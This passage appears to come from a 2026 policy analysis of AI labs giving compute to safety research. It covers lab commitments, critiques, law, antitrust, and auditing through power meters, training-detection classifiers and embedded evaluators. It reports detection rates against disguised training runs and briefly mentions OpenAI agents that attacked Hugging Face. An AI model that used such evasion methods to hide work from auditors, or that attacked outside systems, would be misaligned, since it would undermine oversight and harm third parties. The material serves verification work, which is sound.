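It is less clear what happens to the computing power that the postponed run would have used. If the example lab postponed a 200-megawatt training run for six weeks, it would free about 200,000 megawatt-hours, enough to give safety an extra 100 megawatts for 12 weeks. But the lab could instead use that power to serve customers or do other capabilities research. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use the compute to continue training them, as it might have done anyway. Jacob Young replies that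 an employee would probably expose such a trick. But moving on to the next stage of training wouldn't break Anthropic's promise, so an employee might have nothing to expose.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but safety and security teams can use it, according to Parekh. Safety researchers get the best model first, but not necessarily more power, because the capabilities teams can keep using their chips with an older model.

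The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) contrasts the 14-day wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every three months, and each one makes its research 20% faster. The lab would lose under 3% of its capabilities research with a 14-day wait, and 11% to 16% with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Moving 100 megawatts slows the example lab's research by 11%, so a wait near the bottom of Amodei's range would slow research about as much as the safety share would.

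Parekh's account is the clearest sign that Anthropic is moving resources to safety. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. The new staff can prepare problems without much power, but solving them will take compute, and Parekh lists no commitment to provide it. Anthropic could repeat its July measurement to show how much compute moved with the staff.

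OpenAI replied the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that labs would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each step up. Such a rule controls what a lab may build, but not how it uses its compute along the way. A lab that expected to reach a limit soon might want more safety research, because it could not continue until the safeguards were in place. It might also use the wait to prepare the next increase in capability, so that it could move quickly once the limit rose.

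### The case against letting companies set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written five days after Amodei's September essay, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks he is the wrong person to decide. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines.

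Later events support both sides. Anthropic went public in November, while OpenAI had said it would put off its share sale that year to continue its safety work. But Anthropic then delayed a model at some cost to itself, which is hard to explain if commercial ambition always came first. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the new steps experiments, not permanent commitments, which fits Karpf's point about revision. The dispute over OpenAI's 20% pledge shows how little a company may have to do to say it kept a promise.

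Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a different objection to the Race to the Top. To lead by example, Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence, which gives its rivals a reason to race too. That would be worthwhile if the example were good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks the standard Anthropic sets is "woefully inadequate".

A safety share would give a company even more discretion than a delay does. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has released a new model, and an evaluator inside the company can see whether pretraining has begun. Under a safety share, the company would choose how to classify its own research, which total to divide by and how long to average over. The sensible response to Karpf is for someone outside the company to set these rules, even if companies commit to the share voluntarily.

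### What the law requires now

Neither of the two best-known laws on frontier AI requires developers to devote a set share of their power or compute to safety research. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The Act also requires providers to document the compute and energy used to train a model, but not how they divide compute among different kinds of work.

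The EU comes closest to requiring a split with its 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate resources, including computing resources, but the code doesn't specify an amount. A regulator could ask a signatory how it decided that, for example, 6% of its research compute was appropriate.

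Amodei's November legislative proposals don't appear to include a share either. They cover risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period before new models help build their successors, and capability thresholds that a lab could pass only with better safety and security.

### Disclosure rules and licences

A disclosure rule is the easiest to add. California could require developers to include their compute shares in the safety frameworks they already publish, as Dean and Larsen suggest. But SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, and 100 megawatts of capacity can cost up to $5 billion to build, so the penalty alone would not deter a lab from publishing a false figure. Now that Anthropic sells shares to the public, it could also put the figure in its financial reports, where regulators and investors could take action against it for a misleading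 statement.

A new federal law might prevent states from requiring labs to report compute. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill. A month later, Amodei wrote that any federal law should be mainly a minimum standard, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. If Congress overrides state laws, a state reporting requirement could disappear even if the federal law contains nothing similar.

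Licensing would give a regulator more authority. Amodei proposes that government agencies, or testers they license, should be able to block both the release of a model and further training inside the lab. An agency with that authority could require a lab to give safety research a set share of its power before starting a large run. For instance, it could let the example lab begin a 200-megawatt run only if safety research had received 150 megawatts over the previous quarter, which would also keep the lab from postponing that research until after the run.

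Amodei would have the regulator judge whether a lab has improved safety, not how much power it used for alignment research. That is the better test when people can measure safety, since a lab might get more from 50 well-used megawatts than from 150 badly used ones. But nobody can directly test whether the next model will be safe, which is Bowkis and colleagues' objection to automated alignment and applies here too. A share of power is a poor substitute for evidence of safety, but an auditor can measure it before the dangerous model exists. A regulator could require a minimum share and still block training when the safety evidence was weak.

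### Antitrust

Amodei warns that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because a lab can raise its own safety share without permission, and the legal difficulty starts when competitors agree to do so together.

US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to restrict what they sell. The source of the power therefore matters legally as well as economically. If the leading labs agreed to each take 100 megawatts from the power they use to serve customers, they could sell less at higher prices, as a cartel does.

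An agreement among labs to limit capabilities research would restrict competition to improve the product, even if it did not restrict sales directly. The US Justice Department brought a well-known case against this kind of agreement in 1969, when it accused the large carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled by agreeing not to do so. It would help the labs' defence that they were funding a safety improvement, whereas the carmakers were accused of delaying one. But the labs would still have to persuade a court that customers are better off waiting longer for better AI.

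The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces antitrust risk for joint research, could help labs that wanted to pool their safety compute and share the results. But its protection generally doesn't extend to agreements that restrict what the partners research elsewhere. An agreement on a minimum for safety research would therefore be easier to defend than a shared cap on capabilities research, although only the cap guarantees that capabilities slow down.

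Labs could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, but a favourable answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits. A law requiring every lab to give the same share of its power to alignment research would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because labs would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with competitors. Labs are also generally free to lobby for such a law together. This is the strongest legal reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to ask for regulation even though each could act alone.

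### Conditions on grid connections

Under a power cap, a utility or its regulator could also agree to connect a new data centre only if the developer promised to use part of the electricity for safety research. Nobody appears to have proposed this. Existing connection conditions cover how much power a site can draw and when. For example, utilities can interrupt the supply to sites with provisional connections.

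Utility regulators have some leverage because they control access to the power that labs are short of. But a utility's meter shows how much power a site uses, not what its chips are doing. The company that owns the grid connection often isn't the lab that uses the chips, as when Anthropic rents a data centre from xAI. Utility regulators also have little expertise in AI, and their legal powers mostly concern prices, reliability and fair access to the grid. A state with strict rules would probably lose projects to its neighbours, or to companies that generate their own power.

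A lab can also easily meet a condition on a single site without doing more safety research. Suppose the example lab spreads its 1,000 megawatts evenly over five sites, and one of them must use 15% of its power, or 30 megawatts, for safety. The lab can comply by moving some of its existing 50 megawatts of safety work there.

Instead of imposing a condition, the government would do better to offer a reward, such as a faster connection for capacity that a lab reserves for safety research. If the example lab received an extra 100 megawatts this way, and an auditor confirmed that they went to safety research, capabilities research and customers would keep all the power they had. Other users waiting for a connection would wait longer. A lab would have to show that it couldn't have obtained the same power for general use. Otherwise, the offer would mostly reward it for giving up power that its capabilities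 team was about to receive.

### Whether quotas reward relabelling and waste

A lab that actually moves 100 megawatts to alignment research falls two months behind one that meets the quota by relabelling its projects. In a close race, that delay would put the honest lab at a disadvantage.

A penalty has to be large enough to offset this advantage. Under the model clause in the previous section, a lab that gives safety too little power must give back one and a half times the shortfall. If an auditor catches only half of all cheating, the lab expects to give back three-quarters of what it withheld, so it still gains by cheating. This penalty would deter the lab only if the auditor caught more than two-thirds of cheating. If the auditor caught only a quarter, the lab would have to give back more than four times the shortfall.

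A floor could also cause waste. A lab with a 150-megawatt floor but only enough good experiments to use 60 would have to run 90 megawatts of unneeded work, almost 800,000 megawatt-hours over a year, because idle chips don't count toward the floor. Its safety managers would have no reason to fix inefficient agents, since any power they saved would leave the lab further below its floor.

Relabelling capabilities work as safety research seems more serious than wasting the power. A lab that uses 90 megawatts on pointless safety experiments still slows its capabilities research, which gives people more time to prepare better experiments. Relabelling provides neither the extra time nor any safety research. A regulator can also reduce waste fairly easily by letting a lab save part of its unused share for later in the year or give it to outside safety researchers, as the AI Futures Project suggests.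 The lab then has less reason to invent safety projects, but it still gains more by counting capabilities work towards the floor, and no similar adjustment prevents that.

The alternatives have the same weakness to some degree. For instance, a lab could avoid a waiting period by calling a new frontier model a minor update. Requiring labs to publish their shares, without setting a quota, would give them less reason to cheat, though they would still want to look responsible. It would also show regulators how much the reported shares vary with the definitions used, before any lab's training schedule depended on those shares.

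## Checking that the power was used as promised

An auditor checking the example lab's commitment has to find out how much electricity its chips used, whether they were training or running models, and whether the work counts as safety research. Meters can measure the electricity, and patterns in power use reveal a good deal about the kind of computing. But no instrument can tell safety research from capabilities research, so the auditor has to rely on the lab's records and staff. Dean and Larsen think a thorough audit could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, that is 60 megawatts at the example lab, more than the 50 that safety research began with.

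### Measuring the power

A meter where the electricity enters a data centre also measures cooling and other overhead. If the auditor assumes that a site uses 2.5 times as much power as its chips, a reading of 2,500 megawatts implies 1,000 at the chips. If the true ratio is 2.4, the chips are using about 42 megawatts more than the auditor estimated, a difference equal to most of the original safety budget. The auditor therefore needs meters on the supply to the servers.

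Counting chips and multiplying by their rated power is less accurate than measuring power use directly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which servers built around Nvidia's H100 chips peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, although the manufacturer rates them at 10.2. An auditor who used the rating would overestimate the servers' peak power by about a fifth.

Idle chips also complicate the measurement because they still draw power. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts an idle facility's power at 20 to 25% of its full level. At that rate, if only 60 of the 150 megawatts of chips assigned to safety were busy, as in the earlier example, a meter on that cluster would read about 80 megawatts. The auditor would need the lab's job records to subtract the 20 or so megawatts drawn by idle chips.

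When a lab rents its chips, an auditor can compare the lab's reports with the cloud company's records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use for commercial reasons.

Comparing meters with job logs can also reveal work that the lab didn't log. Over two weeks, the example lab's chips would use 336,000 megawatt-hours at full power. If the meters show that much but the logged jobs and idle chips account for only 320,000, something unlogged has used an average of about 48 megawatts. The comparison works only at sites the auditor knows about.

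Satellites can help find other sites, since large buildings and cooling equipment are hard to hide, but they can't show how a working data centre divides its computing. In the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic and lists both the amount and the allocation of compute among the things that people can verify now or soon, which seems right for the amount.

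### Telling training from inference

When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in step, about once a second. Inference usually lacks this steady rhythm because customers' requests arrive at irregular times.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring chips to verify that large training runs follow the rules. Several groups have since tested how well a checker could recognise training, including when the operator tries to disguise it.

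*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents a classifier that recognises when a chip is training a model. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide every second, including power, temperature and memory use. The researchers developed it with data from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. The readings don't reveal a lab's code or data. But software under the operator's control reports them, so the method needs hardware that stops the operator from falsifying them.

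An outside sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe but gave a detector examples of only the work the operator had declared. The detector then flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training.

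Probes on every chip would be expensive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to study a single meter for a whole facility. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, or it will miss the repeating pattern that training produces in the power draw.

| Study | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
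| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48% to 88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of time windows flagged | At least 99.9% for five disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of five-minute windows detected | 87% of runs detected within a day for the best disguise |

The accuracy figures include how often the detector correctly recognised other work, while the other figures count only the training it caught. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of the disguise they found hardest to detect to at least 98% by adding a rule for the brief dip in power when a model's weights update.

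Disguises also waste compute, which gives a lab short of power a reason not to use them. The ones Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In a small experiment by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that best evaded their facility meter needed 93% more compute to train a model equally well. If the example lab hid 60 megawatts of training this way, it would get only as much training done as it could with 31 megawatts used openly.

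The test conditions are still far from those in a frontier data centre. In the simulated facility, one large job used 90% of the AI power, whereas the example lab would mix many jobs at one site. Kimpson's detector also depends on a recording made while the operator runs only the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm.

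False alarms are another obstacle at this scale. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. A thousand megawatts could power about 1.4 million H100s, and if each had its own detector with false alarms at that rate, the auditor would get around 160,000 an hour. One alarm is too few to establish the rate, but an auditor would still need to combine evidence over time to reduce false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues did this for their simulated facility and got three false alarms in 2,000 days of permitted work.

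Other ways to recognise training are less developed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the precision of the chips' arithmetic an unreliable sign, because developers have trained large models at low precision, even though people often assume that training needs more precision than inference. The paper considers it more promising to monitor whether a model's weights change in memory, and estimated in 2025 that this could be feasible within three years.

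A lab could also divide its work among several cloud companies. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that regulators could probably notice this. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detection requires each cloud company to recognise training on its own chips.

### Why hardware can't reveal purpose

Even a perfect detector of training would settle little about a safety share, because both kinds of research include both kinds of computing.

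| Purpose | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Testing a new recipe for the next flagship model | Agents designing experiments to improve that recipe |
| Safety research | Planting a flaw in a model to see whether monitors catch it | Agents looking for signs of deception |
| Serving customers | Little or none | Answering questions |

A detector is most useful for the bottom row. If the example lab reports that 450 megawatts served customers, those chips shouldn't be running large training jobs. But if the chips are running inference, the detector can't tell whether they are serving customers or the lab's own research agents. As agents take over research, more of that work will look from outside like serving customers.

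Safety testing can also set off a false alarm. A safety team may do a lot of bulk model evaluation, which Kimpson and colleagues warn can produce a rhythm like that of training.

More detailed monitoring wouldn't solve the problem. Even if a chip recorded every program it ran, an auditor couldn't tell from the program alone whether it trained a model to find mistakes in other models' code or to write better code itself, because that depends on the data. Even with the data, the auditor would have to judge how much the result might help capabilities, and people disagree about that. So the auditor has to read project plans, ask researchers what they found, and check whether the lab later used the results in its products.

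### How a Verified Compute Allocation Disclosure works

Dean and Larsen designed the Verified Compute Allocation Disclosure (VCAD) to produce the records for such an audit. It starts with the log of jobs described earlier, which would cover inference as well as research. For inference, the log would record the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the lab later trained on the output. It would usually include the transcript too. The entry for each monitoring job would link to the work being monitored.

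Next, the lab would convert its chip-hours to H100-equivalents. The conversion ratios can change the reported shares considerably. Suppose capabilities research uses 400 of the example lab's 1,000 megawatts on new chips that do 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt as the rest. Its share of compute is 62.5%, but the reported share falls to 57% if the lab assumes the new chips do only twice as much. A commitment in megawatt-hours, like the model clause, avoids most of this problem, but the lab would still need the ratios to show that the safety team isn't getting inferior hardware.

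AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, using the rule about effects described earlier. They would also estimate how much compute sat idle. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for such accounts, with the aim of making standards that are hard to game, are consistent between companies, and don't discourage developers from reducing risks.

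The lab would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its chip ratios, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. The report would also include the 30 or so randomly picked project descriptions. A project that used a tenth of the non-capabilities research compute would have a 10% chance of being picked in each draw.

We can calculate how likely the sample is to include mislabelled work. If a fraction f of the supposed safety compute really went to capabilities, the chance that at least one of 30 draws finds it is:

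1 − (1 − f)^30

| Capabilities work within the example lab's 150 MW for safety | Chance that 30 draws include some of it |
|---|---|
| 3 MW (2%) | 45% |
| 7.5 MW (5%) | 79% |
| 15 MW (10%) | 96% |

If a lab has mislabelled a large block of work, the sample will therefore probably include some of it. But readers still have to recognise it from the lab's own description, and the sample is too small to estimate the total precisely. If three of the 30 projects were capabilities research, the 95% confidence interval for the mislabelled share would run from 2% to 27% of the safety compute, or about 3 to 40 megawatts.

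Finally, an outside auditor would check the report. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see follows the reported split and that the lab isn't using other, hidden compute. Without the second check, a lab could report its main data centres accurately and do the forbidden research elsewhere.

Published reports are often hard to check without this kind of access. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims that 12 AI developers had made about their models. Readers could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. The main reasons included vague wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests, and lack of access to what researchers would need to repeat them.

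### Errors and misreporting

The lab can leave some jobs or a whole site out of the log. Work done for the lab on another company's chips is harder to trace. The lab can also overstate how many chips serve customers, miscalculate the conversion between types of chips, or count capabilities research as safety research.

Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and mislabelled research, partly because these can happen without anyone lying. They want each lab to state explicitly that it is doing neither, which would make it harder for the lab to later excuse a problem as a misunderstanding.

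Deliberate deception could come from executives, or from employees acting without their knowledge. Dean and Larsen expect that a lab's chief executive and board would check the lab's figures more carefully if a false report carried penalties. This checking would help against a project that employees were hiding from executives, but not if the executives wanted to mislead the auditor.

Auditors can also check a lab's claims against outside accounts. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic had published a VCAD for the same months that attributed half of its compute to serving customers, an auditor would have had an obvious discrepancy to investigate. But the auditor couldn't have used the accounts to detect research moved from capabilities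 to safety on paper, because both count as research spending.

### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a lab under pressure would have strong reasons to get around it. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even when a lab is trying to mislead them. Nobody has built such a system, and they say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. The 6% error figure is unrelated to Anthropic's estimate that it used 6% of its research compute for safety.

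Their summary of the auditing proposal doesn't specify what the 6% is a percentage of. It is most likely a percentage of all the lab's compute, since their disclosures express every category that way, but it could be of research compute or of the reported capabilities figure.

The next table shows the worst case under each interpretation. The example lab promised 150 megawatts to safety and 400 to capabilities, and reports that it kept the promise. In the worst case, the whole error is capabilities research that the lab counted as safety. The chips are equally efficient, so a share of compute is also a share of power. The delays come from Gan's formula, assuming a milestone 18 months away and chips that improve by 40% a year.

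| What the 6% is a share of | Possible error | Real safety power | Real capabilities power | Delay to capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 60 MW | 90 MW | 460 MW | 0.7 months |
| Research compute | 33 MW | 117 MW | 433 MW | 1.2 months |
| Reported capabilities compute | 24 MW | 126 MW | 424 MW | 1.4 months |
| No error | 0 MW | 150 MW | 400 MW | 1.9 months |

Under the most likely interpretation, a lab could pass the audit while avoiding almost two-thirds of the delay it had promised to accept. The audit might not even prove that safety research had grown. If the original figure of 50 megawatts were subject to the same error, the true amount could have been anywhere from zero to 110 megawatts before the increase and as low as 90 after it.

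A regulator could require a margin in the reported figures. To be sure that a lab uses at least 150 megawatts for safety and at most 400 for capabilities, it would have to require the lab to report at least 210 for safety and at most 340 for capabilities. An honest lab would then fall 3.3 months behind schedule instead of 1.9 because other labs might cheat. Many labs would presumably rather accept a more intrusive audit.

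The same error matters less for a larger slowdown. In Dean and Larsen's invented disclosures, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and an error of six percentage points can't hide a drop that big. Under a 15% cap, the example lab could use up to 210 megawatts for capabilities without detection, instead of the permitted 150, but the research would still arrive eight months late, compared with 12 if the lab obeyed the cap. VCAD therefore seems better suited to verifying the deep cuts Dean and Larsen want than to verifying the example lab's more modest plan.

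A floor is also easier to verify than a cap. To prove that it met a 150-megawatt floor, the lab can show the auditor safety projects that used 150 megawatts. The auditor needs to know the lab's total power to calculate the share, but doesn't have to classify the other 850 megawatts. To prove that it obeyed a cap on capabilities research, the lab has to account for all its other work, including work by contractors.

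The lab could make its floor even easier to check by reserving a cluster for safety research, with its own meters and access rules. The auditor could then concentrate on one place, and a 6% error there would be only nine megawatts. But the lab would lose the flexibility that Anthropic gets from treating all its compute as one pool. Whenever the safety team had too few experiments to fill the cluster, chips would sit idle or the lab would have to record a transfer. The auditor also couldn't tell from a reserved cluster what the lab's other chips were doing, so it would do little to verify a cap.

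Fuzzy definitions limit what any of these measures can achieve. Westover and Sheffield don't think anyone can perfectly identify which activities will improve capabilities. If auditors disagree about whether a 40-megawatt project counts as safety research, better meters won't help. The auditor can instead report a range, for example that safety received between 120 and 160 megawatts, depending on how two disputed projects are classified.

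### What embedded evaluators can see

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting access to a company's internal systems and staff. This evaluator could do much of what VCAD requires, because deciding whether a project is safety research often means talking to the people who run it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, citing commercially sensitive information such as compute and training details. METR can publish its own conclusions. Anthropic can require redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them.

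The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

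According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent over 11 weeks at Anthropic on the assessment. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although the company gave it free use of its models.

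This suggests METR could see at least some of what a compute auditor would need. But METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not how the company divides its compute, and its access to training figures doesn't mean it checked the July estimate of safety's share.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Neither company appears to have asked its evaluators to audit how it splits its compute between safety and capabilities.

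Adding that task wouldn't require the evaluators to publish much. For the example lab, the public mainly needs to know that safety received at least 15% of chip electricity, how large the error might be, and whether the auditor saw enough to be sure. The lab could keep its total compute and experimental details secret. METR's right to report when a finding depends on redacted evidence would be especially valuable here, because readers could otherwise mistake a heavily restricted audit for a complete one.

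The amount of material to check is a harder problem. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and METR used around $400,000 worth of AI to analyse them and other files. METR's staff couldn't read everything themselves, and worried whether the AI was describing the evidence accurately.

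That comes to about $300 per transcript. If the example lab's auditor examined 1,000 transcripts for each two-week report at the same price, auditing would cost about $8 million a year. Building 100 megawatts can cost billions, so money is unlikely to prevent a good audit. The auditor will find it harder to establish that its AI tools classify research correctly, particularly if those tools come from the lab it is auditing.

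Who pays for an audit also affects how far people trust the result. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for the AI that METR used in the Hugging Face investigation. California lawmakers have passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Certification could set standards for independence, but a lab that makes its commitment in 2027 would need an auditor before 2028.

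### Trade secrets and customer privacy

A full log would be one of a lab's most valuable documents, because anyone reading it could see which research directions get the most compute, which experiments failed, and when the next large training run began. Labs have a legitimate reason to keep it from competitors, and their contracts also limit who can read customers' messages.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to check a lab's records without the lab handing them over. Devices on the data centre's network would capture evidence of what the chips did. The lab would keep this evidence and give the auditor only a signed hash of each record, a short code computed from its contents. The auditor couldn't reconstruct the record from its hash, but would notice if the lab later changed even one character.

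The auditor could then pick records at random and require the lab to load them into a secure computer that both sides trust. The computer would check the records and report only what both sides had agreed on in advance, such as the chip-hours spent on a certain kind of work. This would protect secrets and stop the lab from rewriting its log after learning which jobs the auditor had picked. It wouldn't show whether a job was safety research unless the computer had a reliable way to classify it.

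Some customers forbid the lab to keep their messages, so Dean and Larsen's log omits those transcripts but still records the account, the model and the number of tokens. The auditor has to decide from this limited information whether the work was really for a customer. If such traffic used 100 of the example lab's 450 customer megawatts, the auditor would know much less about how those 100 megawatts were used than about the other 350.

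Detailed power measurements can leak information even though they contain no text or code. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design of AI models and even their weights. A meter that covers a whole building and takes a few readings a second should reveal far less than a probe on each chip taking millions. The building meter would be enough to check the lab's total power and look for large training runs, but the auditor would still need the lab's records to find out who the power was for.
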